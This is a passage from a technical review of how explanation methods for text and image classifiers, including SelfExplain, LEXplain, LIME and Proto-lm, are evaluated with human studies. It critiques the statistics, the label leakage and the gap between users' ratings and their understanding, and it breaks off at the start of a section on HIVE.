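Suppose, with invented numbers, that the linear layer gives the review an 80% probability of being positive. If the local layer gives 35% without "a joy to watch" and 85% without "the plot is thin", the phrases' relevance scores are 0.45 and −0.05. SelfExplain displays only the top-ranked phrases, so the reader would see "a joy to watch" but not "the plot is thin".

This score is a kind of attribution because it measures how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Rajagopal and colleagues took the idea from methods for explaining image classifiers, which also compare activations inside the network. SelfExplain's score counts as built-in because the local layer is trained together with the transformer. If an engineer trained the same layer on top of a finished classifier, it would be a post-hoc technique.

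The formula is a less direct measure than it looks, because it doesn't delete the phrase from the sentence. The transformer has already mixed information from the whole sentence into every word's vector, so the subtraction doesn't give the vector the transformer would have produced without the phrase. *LEXPLAIN* (Ahia, Gonen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that builds on SelfExplain, reverses the subtraction to sentence minus phrase. Training can compensate by reversing the signs in $W_v$, so both versions can give the same output.

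The ranking of the phrases also depends little on the linear layer. Within one sentence, $l_Y[c]$ is the same for every phrase, so the order depends only on $s_j[c]$, which comes from the local layer. The linear layer affects the ranking only by determining which category $c$ is.

### The global layer retrieves phrases from the training data

SelfExplain keeps a store of all the phrases in its training data. The vector of a stored phrase $q$ is the average of its words' embeddings, which, unlike the vectors $h_i$, do not depend on the surrounding sentence. The global layer compares each stored phrase with the new sentence by cosine similarity:

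$$d(u_S,q)=\frac{u_S\cdot q}{\|u_S\|\,\|q\|}$$

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The layer retrieves the $K$ phrases with the highest values. Rajagopal and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between $K=5$ and $K=10$. They recommend five phrases for tasks like this one because people found longer lists harder to understand.

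The SelfExplain paper calls the retrieved phrases the "most influential" concepts, but the formula measures cosine similarity, not influence. Koh and Liang's influence functions do estimate a training example's effect on a prediction, and Han and colleagues checked those estimates by retraining. A stored phrase can be close to a new review even if the model would have made the same prediction without it, perhaps because the training data contain hundreds of similar phrases. The layer can also miss a training phrase that had a large effect on the model's weights, because that phrase can be far from the review. The formula also ignores the label of the review that a phrase came from, so the layer can retrieve praise to explain a negative review.

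### What training does, and what the prediction ignores

During training, both added layers also try to predict the correct category. The global layer does this from a weighted sum of the retrieved phrases, and the local layer from a weighted sum of its outputs for the individual phrases:

$$l_G=\mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(W_u\,g\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k q_k\Bigr)+b_u\Bigr),\qquad l_L=\sum_{j\neq S}w_j s_j$$

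Each of the three outputs has a loss that falls as the correct category becomes more probable. Training minimises their weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_Y+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_G+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_L$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were 0.1 in the main accuracy results. The extra terms change the transformer's weights, so the phrases influence the model during training. But deleting both layers after training would not change any predictions. A concept bottleneck model, in contrast, could not predict anything without its concepts.

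The local loss also conflicts with the relevance score. It trains the layer to give the correct category a high probability in $s_j$, which is supposed to be the output without phrase $j$. When the prediction is correct, raising that probability lowers the phrase's relevance. Nothing in the loss requires the most important phrases to have the highest scores.

Rajagopal and colleagues checked how often the layers gave the same answer on SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. On F1, where 100% is perfect agreement, the local layer scored 96.6% against the linear layer and the global layer scored 100%. They conclude that the explanation layers lead to the same predictions. But layers can reach the same prediction from different evidence, so this agreement does not show that the prediction is based on the explanation layers.

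The extra layers caused almost no loss of accuracy. With five retrieved phrases, accuracy on the film reviews rose from 93.4% to 94.6% for XLNet and from 94.8% to 95.1% for RoBERTa. Across five datasets, the only loss was 0.2 points, for XLNet on a task of sorting questions by type.

### What the judges saw and answered

The 14 judges were graduate students in computer science. Each saw 50 sentences from the film-review collection, with explanations from the XLNet version of SelfExplain and from two standard methods: gradient saliency, which marks words in the review, and influence functions, which retrieve whole training sentences. Rajagopal and colleagues hid the names of the methods and shuffled their order. For the justification and understandability questions, the judges also saw the predicted and true labels.

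For the two standard methods, Rajagopal and colleagues followed the setup of Han and colleagues, who had also drawn 50 random sentences from the same collection. Han and colleagues used a smaller classifier than SelfExplain. Because influence functions take so much computation, they trained only the last four layers of a transformer, BERT, plus its final prediction layer, on 10,000 sentences, and reached 89.6% accuracy. If Rajagopal and colleagues also used that classifier, the judges were comparing explanations of two different models, with SelfExplain about five percentage points more accurate. Han and colleagues ran no study with people, but ended their paper by asking how users would interpret such explanations and whether the explanations would establish trust.

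Rajagopal and colleagues took their questions from the Frogger study by Ehsan and colleagues and from the trust rankings of Singh, Jin and their colleagues, but changed the form of each.

| Judgement | Earlier form | Form for SelfExplain | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate justification | Agreement, on five points, that a reason justifies the action | "which explanations better justified the prediction" | A gain of 32% |
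| Understandability | Agreement, on five points, that a reason helped the person understand the agent's behaviour | Select the explanation "they perceived to be the more understandable" | A 29% improvement over the best rival |
| Trust | Rank the techniques by how much they make you trust the model | Rate from 1 to 5 "how much trust did each of the model explanations instill" | A higher mean than both rivals, shown in a chart |

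The understandability question changed most, because SelfExplain's judges only had to choose the clearest explanation. A short phrase can be the clearest without telling anyone much about the classifier. Rajagopal and colleagues wanted explanations that leave a non-expert "equipped to verify the model predictions", but the judges were computer science students, who are not typical non-experts, and they had nothing to verify because they could see the true label.

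The true label affects the justification question too. A judge who knows that a review is positive, and that the classifier got it right, can pick the explanation that contains the best praise. At 94.6% accuracy, SelfExplain would misclassify fewer than three of 50 typical sentences, so nearly all the predictions must have been correct, and the judges saw little of how its explanations read when the prediction is wrong.

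Changing the trust question from a ranking to a rating was an improvement in one respect, because ratings can show, as rankings cannot, that people distrust every method or like two of them equally. But readers need the average ratings to see this, and the text of the paper gives only their order. The text also describes the 32% gain in adequate justification as a gain in "perceived usefulness", the older term from technology-acceptance research, so the same question appears under two names.

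SelfExplain also had the advantage of showing phrases from both the review and the training data, while each standard method showed only one kind of evidence. Rong and colleagues list a study in which people did better with a combination of local and global explanations than with either alone. People may therefore have preferred SelfExplain partly because it gave them more information. A heat map shown together with a training sentence would have been a fairer comparison.

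### How large the gains might be

Rajagopal and colleagues do not state whether 32% and 29% are relative gains or percentage points, and the difference between the two is large. They also give no confidence intervals for these results and no measure of agreement among the judges.

The 29% gain in understandability could be in percentage points or relative. Assuming for simplicity that judges chose the other two methods equally often, a gain of 29 percentage points means they chose SelfExplain in about 53% of cases and each of the others in about 24%. A relative gain of 29% means the shares were about 39% and 30%, so judges chose one of the other two methods in most cases.

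The size of the sample matters as well. Suppose that each of the 50 sentences yields one verdict, such as the majority choice of the judges, and that SelfExplain wins 60% of them. The 95% confidence interval extends on either side by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{50}}\approx 0.136$$

or about 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The same method gives a margin of about 23 points for the *gap* between SelfExplain and its best rival. A gap of 29 points would be clear of zero. The relative reading implies a gap of only 9 points, which chance could easily produce.

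Fourteen judges with 50 sentences each made 700 judgements per question. If these were all independent, the margin of error around 60% would shrink to about 4 points. They cannot be fully independent, because a person who likes short phrases will keep choosing them, and when a sentence happens to yield a good phrase, several judges will prefer it. The right margin is probably between 4 and 14 points, and a figure for agreement between the judges would have helped narrow that range. The preference is believable, especially since it appeared on all three questions, but its size is uncertain.

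### Can people predict the classifier's output?

Rajagopal and colleagues also ran a small simulatability test. Three judges studied a few examples, then tried to predict the classifier's output for 16 sentences, with and without SelfExplain's explanations. Their success improved by 22% on average when they had the explanations.

The sentences were well chosen, with four each of correct positive, correct negative, wrong positive and wrong negative predictions. A judge who ignored the classifier and always gave the true sentiment would be right on exactly half. To do better, a judge needs information about the model, which the preference questions never required.

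With so few cases, however, the result is very imprecise. Three judges and 16 sentences make 48 judgements in each condition. If these were independent and success was near 50%, the margin for the difference between conditions would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{48}+\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{48}}\approx 0.20$$

A gain of 22 percentage points would then have an interval from about 2 to 42. If the 22% is relative, it could mean a rise from 50% to 61%, and the interval would run from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 31. Three people judging the same sentence are also likely to make the same mistakes, and counting only the 16 sentences as independent widens the margin to about 35 points. Rajagopal and colleagues say the test was too expensive to run on a larger scale.

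The judges may also have guessed the classifier's prediction from the explanation. One review begins "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but goes on to call the film heart-warming, and the global layer retrieved "spell binding fun" for it. Anyone who sees that phrase will correctly guess that the classifier predicted "positive", but won't learn how it weighed the complaints against the praise. The local phrases for the same review included "corny" and "schmaltzy", which suggest the opposite prediction.

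The test included no rival method, so it cannot show that SelfExplain helps more than a heat map would. A later study, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), did include rivals. It tested how well people could predict a model's output using explanations from several concept-based methods on two text datasets. Without explanations, people predicted correctly 80.8% of the time on Beer and 70.8% on AGnews. The rival methods' explanations raised accuracy but generally left people less confident, so a confidence or trust rating would have ranked them below no explanation at all.

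### What happens when phrases are removed or used alone

Two further experiments tested the phrases on classifiers. In one, Rajagopal and colleagues took 50 film-review sentences and deleted the phrase that the local layer ranked highest in each. On the shortened sentences, SelfExplain's accuracy fell by about 14%, a drop they report as statistically significant, and human judges' accuracy fell by 7%.

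This is their most direct evidence that the local phrases matter to the prediction, because they changed the input and observed the output. But deleting any phrase of similar length might hurt accuracy, and they give no figure for deleting random phrases. Some cases are also odd. One review praises the acting, costumes, music, cinematography and sound as "all astounding". When the researchers deleted "the acting", the prediction flipped from positive to negative, although the rest of the praise was still there. "The acting" is a poor justification for calling a review positive, yet the output depended on it. The flip may have had more to do with grammar than with sentiment, because the sentence now began with a gap.

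The other experiment tested sufficiency, or whether an explanation alone indicates the predicted label. It used FRESH, which aims to ensure faithfulness by training a new BERT-based classifier on only the extracted explanations, not the rest of the review. With the phrases that SelfExplain retrieved from its training data, this classifier scored 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the full text.

A handful of phrases from *other* reviews probably do better than the review itself because of how SelfExplain selects them. It searches with the summary vector $u_S$, which its linear layer also turns into a prediction with 94.6% accuracy. The choice of phrases can therefore encode that prediction, and the BERT classifier only has to decode it.

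For the same reason, a high score does not establish faithfulness. A program could attach the word "excellent" to every positive prediction of some model and "dreadful" to every negative one. Its explanations would be perfectly sufficient without showing how the model made its predictions. That guarantee of faithfulness covers only the new classifier, which has nothing but the phrases to rely on, and not SelfExplain, whose linear layer does not receive them.

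Phrases from the review itself did much worse when Ahia and colleagues ran the same kind of test with phrases limited to five words. With only two possible answers, the new classifier recovered the original prediction for 65% of film reviews from SelfExplain's top local phrase and for 69% from the top two. Readers who see just the top phrase will often lack the information needed to tell what the original prediction was.

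### Retrieved phrases that contradict the review

The appendix to the SelfExplain paper contains 13 sample explanations from the best film-review model. Some of them would puzzle any reader.

| Review | Top phrases from the review | Phrases retrieved from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| "very bad" | "very bad" | "held my interest precisely"; "intriguing, observant"; "held my interest" |
| "nervous breakdowns are not entertaining" | "nervous breakdowns"; "are not entertaining" | "mesmerizing portrait" |
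| A complaint that the film is slow, overlong and short on events | "too little happens" and two others | "his reserved but existential poignancy"; "very moving and revelatory footnote" |
| A film that "offers much to enjoy" | "much to enjoy" and two others | "feel like you ate a reeses without the peanut butter" |

In six of the 13 samples, the retrieved phrases clearly express the opposite sentiment to the review. In another six, they fit the review. For example, SelfExplain retrieves "infuriating" for "too much of the humor falls flat". For the remaining sample, a rave review, it retrieves only the word "bang".

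A printing error is unlikely. Rajagopal and colleagues print the same pairs in more than one version of the paper, and moving the last column up or down by a row would still leave at least two of the three negative reviews above next to praise. The table omits the predicted labels, so the classifier may have misclassified some of these reviews. But a model with about 95% accuracy is unlikely to have treated "very bad" as praise.

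These samples are hard to reconcile with the perfect agreement between the global layer and the linear layer, if that agreement also held for the model in the appendix. The global layer predicts from the retrieved phrases alone, so to reach "negative" for "very bad", it would have to treat "held my interest" as a sign of a negative review. The layer may have learned to use certain phrases as markers for a category regardless of their meaning. The complaint about the missing peanut butter is consistent with this, since it appears twice among the samples, both times beside a favourable review. A second classifier could learn those markers and score well on the sufficiency test, but they would mislead a person who reads the words in their normal sense.

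The paper's main text shows five different samples, this time with the predicted labels, and the retrieved phrases mostly suit the predictions. For example, SelfExplain retrieves "empty theatres" and "tumble weed" for a complaint about an incomprehensible story. The judges rated 50 sentences, which may have had a lower proportion of contradictory phrases than the appendix samples. If the proportion was similar, the judges preferred SelfExplain despite the contradictions, perhaps because the phrases from the review itself were usually sensible.

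### A later study with SelfExplain as the baseline

Ahia and colleagues, whose team included two of SelfExplain's creators, reported in 2023 that in many cases its explanations "do not align intuitively with the predictions". For example, when a review praised "a solid performance" in the film *Big Bad Love*, the prediction was positive but SelfExplain's explanation was "big bad love". They also dropped the global layer from their new model because initial experiments showed no difference with or without it.

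Their remedy, LEXplain, uses a list of 2,470 words that usually express sentiment. When a phrase contains a listed word, an extra loss term pushes $s_j$, the output "without" that phrase, towards equal probabilities for all categories. This lowers the score that SelfExplain subtracts from the prediction, so the phrase's relevance rises. For the *Big Bad Love* review, LEXplain chose "a solid performance".

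The human evaluation resembled the earlier one. Computer science graduate students judged 50 sentences from each of three datasets, with three students per dataset. They saw the true and predicted labels and compared SelfExplain's explanations with LEXplain's, but could also answer that both or neither were satisfactory. Ahia and colleagues counted the most common answer for each sentence.

| Verdict | Film reviews | Toxic tweets, first dataset | Toxic tweets, second dataset |
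|---|---|---|---|
| LEXplain preferred | 28% | 24% | 34% |
| SelfExplain preferred | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Both satisfactory | 36% | 24% | 42% |
| Neither satisfactory | 26% | 46% | 16% |

On the film reviews, 28% against 10% is 14 sentences against five. A sign test on those 19 sentences gives a p-value of about 0.06, so this dataset alone is only suggestive. Across all three datasets the count is 43 against 12, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance.

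The additional answers are more informative than which method won. The judges found neither explanation satisfactory for 26% of the film reviews, and this was the most common verdict on one of the toxicity datasets. The 2021 results on justification and understandability could not show this, because those questions were only about which explanation was better. SelfExplain's explanation was preferred, or was one of two satisfactory ones, for 46% of the film reviews, a modest result for a method that had beaten two standard techniques on the same kind of text.

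The 2023 comparison was between two self-explaining models, so it did not retest whether people rate SelfExplain above heat maps and training sentences. It does show that developers can get higher ratings by training a model to favour words that people already associate with sentiment, which makes LEXplain's phrases look more like reasons. Ahia and colleagues acknowledge that this training does not guarantee that the phrases reflect how the model makes its predictions.

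## Testing whether people can predict the model: five explanation methods compared

SelfExplain's prediction test used three judges and 16 sentences, and didn't compare SelfExplain with any other method. A year earlier, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran a much larger test of five explanation methods in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They designed it so that participants could not do well just by guessing the correct classification or by reading the model's output off the explanation. Most of the methods did not clearly improve participants' predictions of the model's output.

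### The five methods

Hase and Bansal used two datasets. The first contained 10,662 excerpts from film reviews, which a classifier sorted into positive and negative. The second was tabular data, with each row describing one of 15,682 people by attributes such as age and occupation. The classifier predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

| Method | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
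| LIME | Five words or attributes with their weights, and the output that LIME's simple model gives |
| Anchor | A rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction will very probably stay the same |
| Decision Boundary | A series of small edits that ends in the opposite prediction, with the model's margin at each step |
| Prototype | The most similar stored example, and up to six words or attributes that made it similar |
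| Composite | All four of the above, with only the last step of the Decision Boundary series |

LIME, Anchor and Decision Boundary are post-hoc techniques that work on any classifier. The Prototype method is a self-explaining model. A neural network $g$ turns the input $x$ into a vector, and the score for category $c$ depends on the closest prototype in that category:

$$f(x)_c=\max_{p\in P_c} e^{-\|g(x)-p\|^2}$$

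$P_c$ is the set of prototypes for the category, 40 for the reviews and 20 for the income data. The model predicts the category of the nearest prototype, so the example the reader sees determined the prediction. The Prototype model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network, at 80.6% against 80.9% on the reviews and 81.9% against 83.5% on the income data. People who used it were therefore predicting a different model from everyone else.

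### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for new inputs. Participants first studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations. They then predicted the output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. They could not look at the examples while predicting.

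In counterfactual simulation, people predict the model's output for an edited version of an input. Participants saw the original input, its true label, the model's prediction for it and the edited version. They did this task once without explanations and once with an explanation of the model's original prediction.

Hase and Bansal built several controls into these tests.

- Participants made every prediction before and after seeing explanations, so the result for each method is a change from a baseline.
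- Right and wrong predictions were equally common, for positive and negative cases alike. A participant who always gave the true label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the prediction and half did not.
- No explanation described the item that participants had to predict. LIME displays a predicted probability, so anyone who sees LIME's explanation of the test item can usually read off the answer. Three earlier studies had explained the same items that they tested.
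- Participants had to answer every question. Otherwise a method could score well by explaining a few cases clearly and leaving people to skip the rest.

No control group repeated the test without explanations. In the forward test, participants saw the examples again before the second round, which could have improved their predictions by itself.

### Small gains and wide intervals

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them returned for a second test with a different method and different material. After exclusions, there were 39 tests and 2,166 responses, or about four tests for each combination of method and material. Before they saw explanations, participants predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for the income data.

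The table shows the change in accuracy after people saw explanations, in percentage points, with the margin of the 95% confidence interval. Each response is counted twice, once by material and once by type of test.

| Method | Reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
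| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. LIME helped on the income data (p = 0.014), and the Prototype model helped in counterfactual tests (p = 0.032). Both effects could be anywhere from slight to large, since the intervals run from about 2 to 20 points for LIME and 1 to 18 for the Prototype model.

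Both results could also be due to chance. The table contains ten comparisons by material and ten by type of test. If no method had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time. The study's evidence that none of these methods helps a lot in general is stronger than its evidence that LIME or prototypes help. The study also doesn't establish a ranking of the methods, because their intervals overlap heavily.

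Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see the explanation and the input side by side, as they could in the counterfactual test. Some participants complained that they could not remember what they had learned by the time they had to make forward predictions.

A larger experiment supports the point about memory. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted a neural network's output for wines or mushrooms. Some learned from a decision tree (a set of if-then rules) and others from a table of weights for each attribute. People with the rules predicted the mushroom model's output correctly in 78.7% of trials with the tree on screen, but in 63.9% when they had to remember it. People with the weights did about equally well with or without the table on screen.

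The better format also depended on the data. With the explanation on screen, people predicted the model more accurately on mushrooms with rules (78.7%) than with weights (65.6%). On wines, when they worked from memory, they were more accurate with weights (72.3%) than with rules (63.9%). People found it harder to change an attribute so that the prediction flipped. On wines, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check, so typical users might do worse.

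An example from Hase and Bansal shows how an explanation can help with a counterfactual. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and the edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a small negative one. The edit kept both positive words, so the prediction was likely to stay the same. With LIME or Prototype explanations, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

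In the other item, the model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the prediction became negative. Anchor's rule, that the review contained "bittersweet", no longer applied. LIME gave every word a weight below 0.04, so nothing suggested that these changes would matter. Only 7 of 13 answers were right. An explanation of one prediction often doesn't include what would have changed it.

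### Ratings did not predict success

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" This is a more careful question than asking which explanation is easier to understand. They told participants to rate explanations highly if they revealed the model's reasons, even if the prediction was wrong. Average ratings did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions.

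LIME and the Composite method received the highest ratings on both types of data. On the income data, their average ratings were similar (5.36 for LIME and 5.10 for the Composite), but LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the model by 11 points, while the Composite barely raised it.

Hase and Bansal checked whether people were more likely to predict correctly after an explanation they had rated highly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on the reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on the income data. They found no evidence of a relationship, but these ranges don't rule out a modest one. Their analysis also used whether the final answer was right, not whether the explanation had improved it, so someone could rate an explanation highly and answer correctly because the item was easy.

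Even so, researchers cannot use ratings in place of a prediction test if a one-point difference in ratings corresponds to a gain of at most five points.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

Label leakage occurs when a person can work out the model's output from the explanation alone. Some judges may have done this with SelfExplain's retrieved phrases.

Leakage is hard to avoid, because a good reason usually points to its conclusion. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) used a language model in place of a human reader and found that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one standard collection and 97% in another. The paper does not treat leakage as a fault in itself. It proposes a score that separates leaking explanations from the rest:

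$$\mathrm{LAS}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k\in\{0,1\}}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\bigl(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\bigr)$$

Here $k_i$ is 1 if explanation $i$ leaks and 0 otherwise, and $n_k$ is the number of explanations in each group. The first term in the brackets is 1 if the reader predicts the output correctly from the input $x_i$ and the explanation $\hat e_i$. The second is 1 if the reader does so from the input alone.

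Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 35 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5. The plain average is a gain of 27 points, but the adjusted score, which weights both groups equally, is 15. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) objects that it is unclear why this averaging should solve the problem when the leaking explanations are trivial, since they still make up half of the score. Its own solution, similar to Hase and Bansal's, is to provide no explanations at test time.

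Balancing right and wrong predictions does not remove every shortcut either. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of people and tested them on equal numbers of the explained model's right and wrong predictions. On several datasets, the language models predicted more than 70% of the explained model's outputs correctly without seeing explanations or examples of its behaviour. Always giving the true label would score only 50%, so the language models must also have matched at least 40% of that model's errors, presumably because the same inputs confuse both. A study needs a baseline without explanations to detect this.

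Poché and colleagues then tested a remedy from an earlier paper led by Poché, which hides the names of the categories behind labels such as "Class_1". They added a deliberately empty explanation that only named the predicted category, such as "surgeon". It scored higher than every real concept-based method they tested, because it revealed what the hidden labels meant. They recommend including an explanation that leaks the category names in any such test, because if it scores highest, the test is rewarding leakage.

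### Proto-lm and the labels beside its examples

Proto-lm (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) is a self-explaining text model with a layer of prototypes on top of a transformer. It measures how similar an input is to each prototype and computes its prediction from those similarities. To make a prototype readable, it displays the closest training example from the same category. Unlike SelfExplain, Proto-lm cannot make a prediction without the layer that explains it.

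Xie and colleagues recruited workers online and had three of them judge each of 50 examples per task. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Workers saw either the five most similar training examples or words highlighted by one of three attribution methods (LIME, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop). Guided Backprop is a gradient method that keeps only positive signals as it works backwards through the network.

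| Explanation | Film reviews | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random training examples | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided Backprop | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Proto-lm | 90.0% | 92.0% |

The figures are the shares of the model's decisions that workers reproduced. Xie and colleagues conclude that their method works best on both tasks, but its lead over LIME is small. Three workers judged each of the 50 reviews, making 150 judgements, so a 2.7-point lead is a difference of four judgements. Even if all 150 were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 7 points.

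The larger problem is that the labels can leak the answer. In the sample questionnaire, the worker sees a review and five matched reviews, each labeled with its sentiment, and has to identify the model's decision. All five labels are positive, so the worker can answer "positive" without reading any of the reviews.

The result for random examples suggests that many workers did rely on these labels. Most people can tell whether a short film review is positive, and the model was right about 97% of the time, so a worker who ignored the examples should have matched it on nearly every review. Workers who saw random examples, which have mixed labels, matched it only 42.3% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Either the labels misled them or they answered carelessly, and both possibilities weaken the comparison.

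The labels are a legitimate part of the explanation, because Proto-lm classifies an input by its similarity to prototypes of known categories. But workers can copy a label without understanding why the model treated the examples as similar. Hase and Bansal's forward test would be fairer. Workers would study some inputs with their prototypes and then predict the model's output for new inputs shown without prototypes.

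The rival methods had their own form of leakage, since green marked positive words and red marked negative ones. Their questionnaire also differed, because workers had to choose "the primary sentiment" of the review, not the model's decision. The model is right 97% of the time, so the two answers are nearly always the same, and Xie and colleagues do not report balancing right and wrong predictions. Their figures therefore mostly measure how well people classify reviews when given various hints.

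### Feeling informed without being informed

Hase and Bansal compared ratings with predictions. Other researchers have compared what people say about their own understanding with what they can answer.

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested LIME on 24 people and SHAP on 22, most of whom had experience in data science but not in explainable AI. The model classified Boston homes as low, medium or high priced. In a trial run, people had relied on what they already knew about attributes such as crime rates instead of reading the explanations, so the researchers renamed the attributes F1 to F5.

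Participants studied explanations of the model's predictions for three homes, then answered questions about how the attributes of two new homes would affect their predictions. The model's prediction was less certain for the second new home. LIME and SHAP users did not differ significantly in their overall scores, but SHAP users' average fell from 8.18 on the first new home to 5.55 on the second.

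Jalali and colleagues asked 20 participants which home had been harder. Fifteen chose the first, and one of them explained that by the second home it was clear how to use the charts. None of the 15 had answered the questions about the second home correctly. They had become more comfortable with the charts and mistook this for understanding. Confidence at the end of the study matched scores among SHAP users but not among LIME users, whose most confident group had a median score of 10, compared with 11 for the least confident group.

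The charts caused some of the mistakes. The SHAP charts changed scale from one home to the next, so an attribute that hardly mattered could have a long bar. Eight SHAP users said the inconsistent scaling had misled them.

Participants also predicted the model's output for two homes that it had put in the wrong price band. They got 35 of 92 answers right, while random guessing among the three bands would give about 31. SHAP users often named the true price band instead of the one the model predicted. After all participants had seen explanations of other mistakes and of similar homes with different predictions, they got 54 right. This was their second attempt at the same two homes, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

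In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues studied a different mistake, reading more into an explanation than it contains. They showed 200 people four explanations of models that predict disease risk. For each explanation, participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

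| Explanation | Correct about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two attributes | 85% |
| Bar chart of each attribute's overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual ("had your glucose been 150...") | 53% |
| The model itself, as an equation or a decision tree | 50% |

People did much worse on statements that the explanation could not settle. The best result was 39%, for counterfactuals, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. For example, the bar chart shows how much the model uses body mass index overall, but not whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk. Many participants thought it showed the direction too.

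People who made this kind of mistake with the bar chart or the model itself were also more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". Participants had rated the bar chart and the map the easiest to understand, and Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are more misleading.

Their data support a weaker version of this. People misread the bar chart and the map significantly more often than the counterfactuals, but not significantly more often than the model itself, which they found hard to understand. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been harder. The attributes kept their real names, so someone who knows that obesity is linked to diabetes might agree that a higher body mass index raises the risk without misreading the chart.

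People understood the model itself, shown as an equation or a small decision tree, less well than any other explanation, even though it is completely faithful. This result is relevant to self-explaining models.

Explanations in plain language also raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict a language model's answers to altered questions. With the model's own explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

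### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the prediction. Most methods give a single example, such as a house with 95 square metres of living space. Newer methods give a range for each attribute, such as 90 to 100 square metres, within which the changed prediction holds.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether using intervals in counterfactuals helps. They split 236 people into four groups, which saw either interval counterfactuals, single counterfactuals, SHAP importance scores or no explanation. The model estimated the prices of Dutch houses, and each counterfactual listed the changes that would lower its estimate by €50,000.

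In the first 20 trials, people saw the house, the model's estimate and the explanation, and then guessed the true price. Only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations (p < 0.05). In the next 20 trials, people saw only the house and guessed both the true price and the model's estimate. The four groups did not differ significantly on either guess.

In the last part, people chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations (p < 0.01) when all ten of the house's attributes were visible, but the groups behaved alike when the researchers hid three of them.

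Röber and colleagues describe the first result as an improvement in "model understanding", but people could reduce their errors in those trials by staying closer to the model's estimate, which was on the screen. The interval group also later relied on the model most. Intervals made no detectable difference when people had to predict the model's estimate, which was the direct test of understanding. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that little understanding carried over to new houses.

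Relying more on the model may still have helped, since people's errors tended to be larger when they relied on themselves. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether people relied on it appropriately. Intervals might have made people just as willing to follow a worse model.

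## HIVE: four ways of explaining image classifiers tested on 950 people

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of film reviews and income data. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used photographs and addressed a question that users of AI systems often face, which is whether a prediction is right. HIVE, short for Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations, is a set of tasks for comparing explanations in very different forms, such as heat maps and prototypes. Kim and colleagues tried it on one post-hoc method and three self-explaining models, in 19 studies with 50 people each. With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. The method with the best score on one of the two main tasks also led people to accept the most wrong predictions on the other.

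### How the four methods work

GradCAM explains an ordinary image classifier that has already been trained. It uses gradients from the network's last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the picture for patterns) to find the areas that contributed most to the predicted category, and shows them as a heat map over the photograph.

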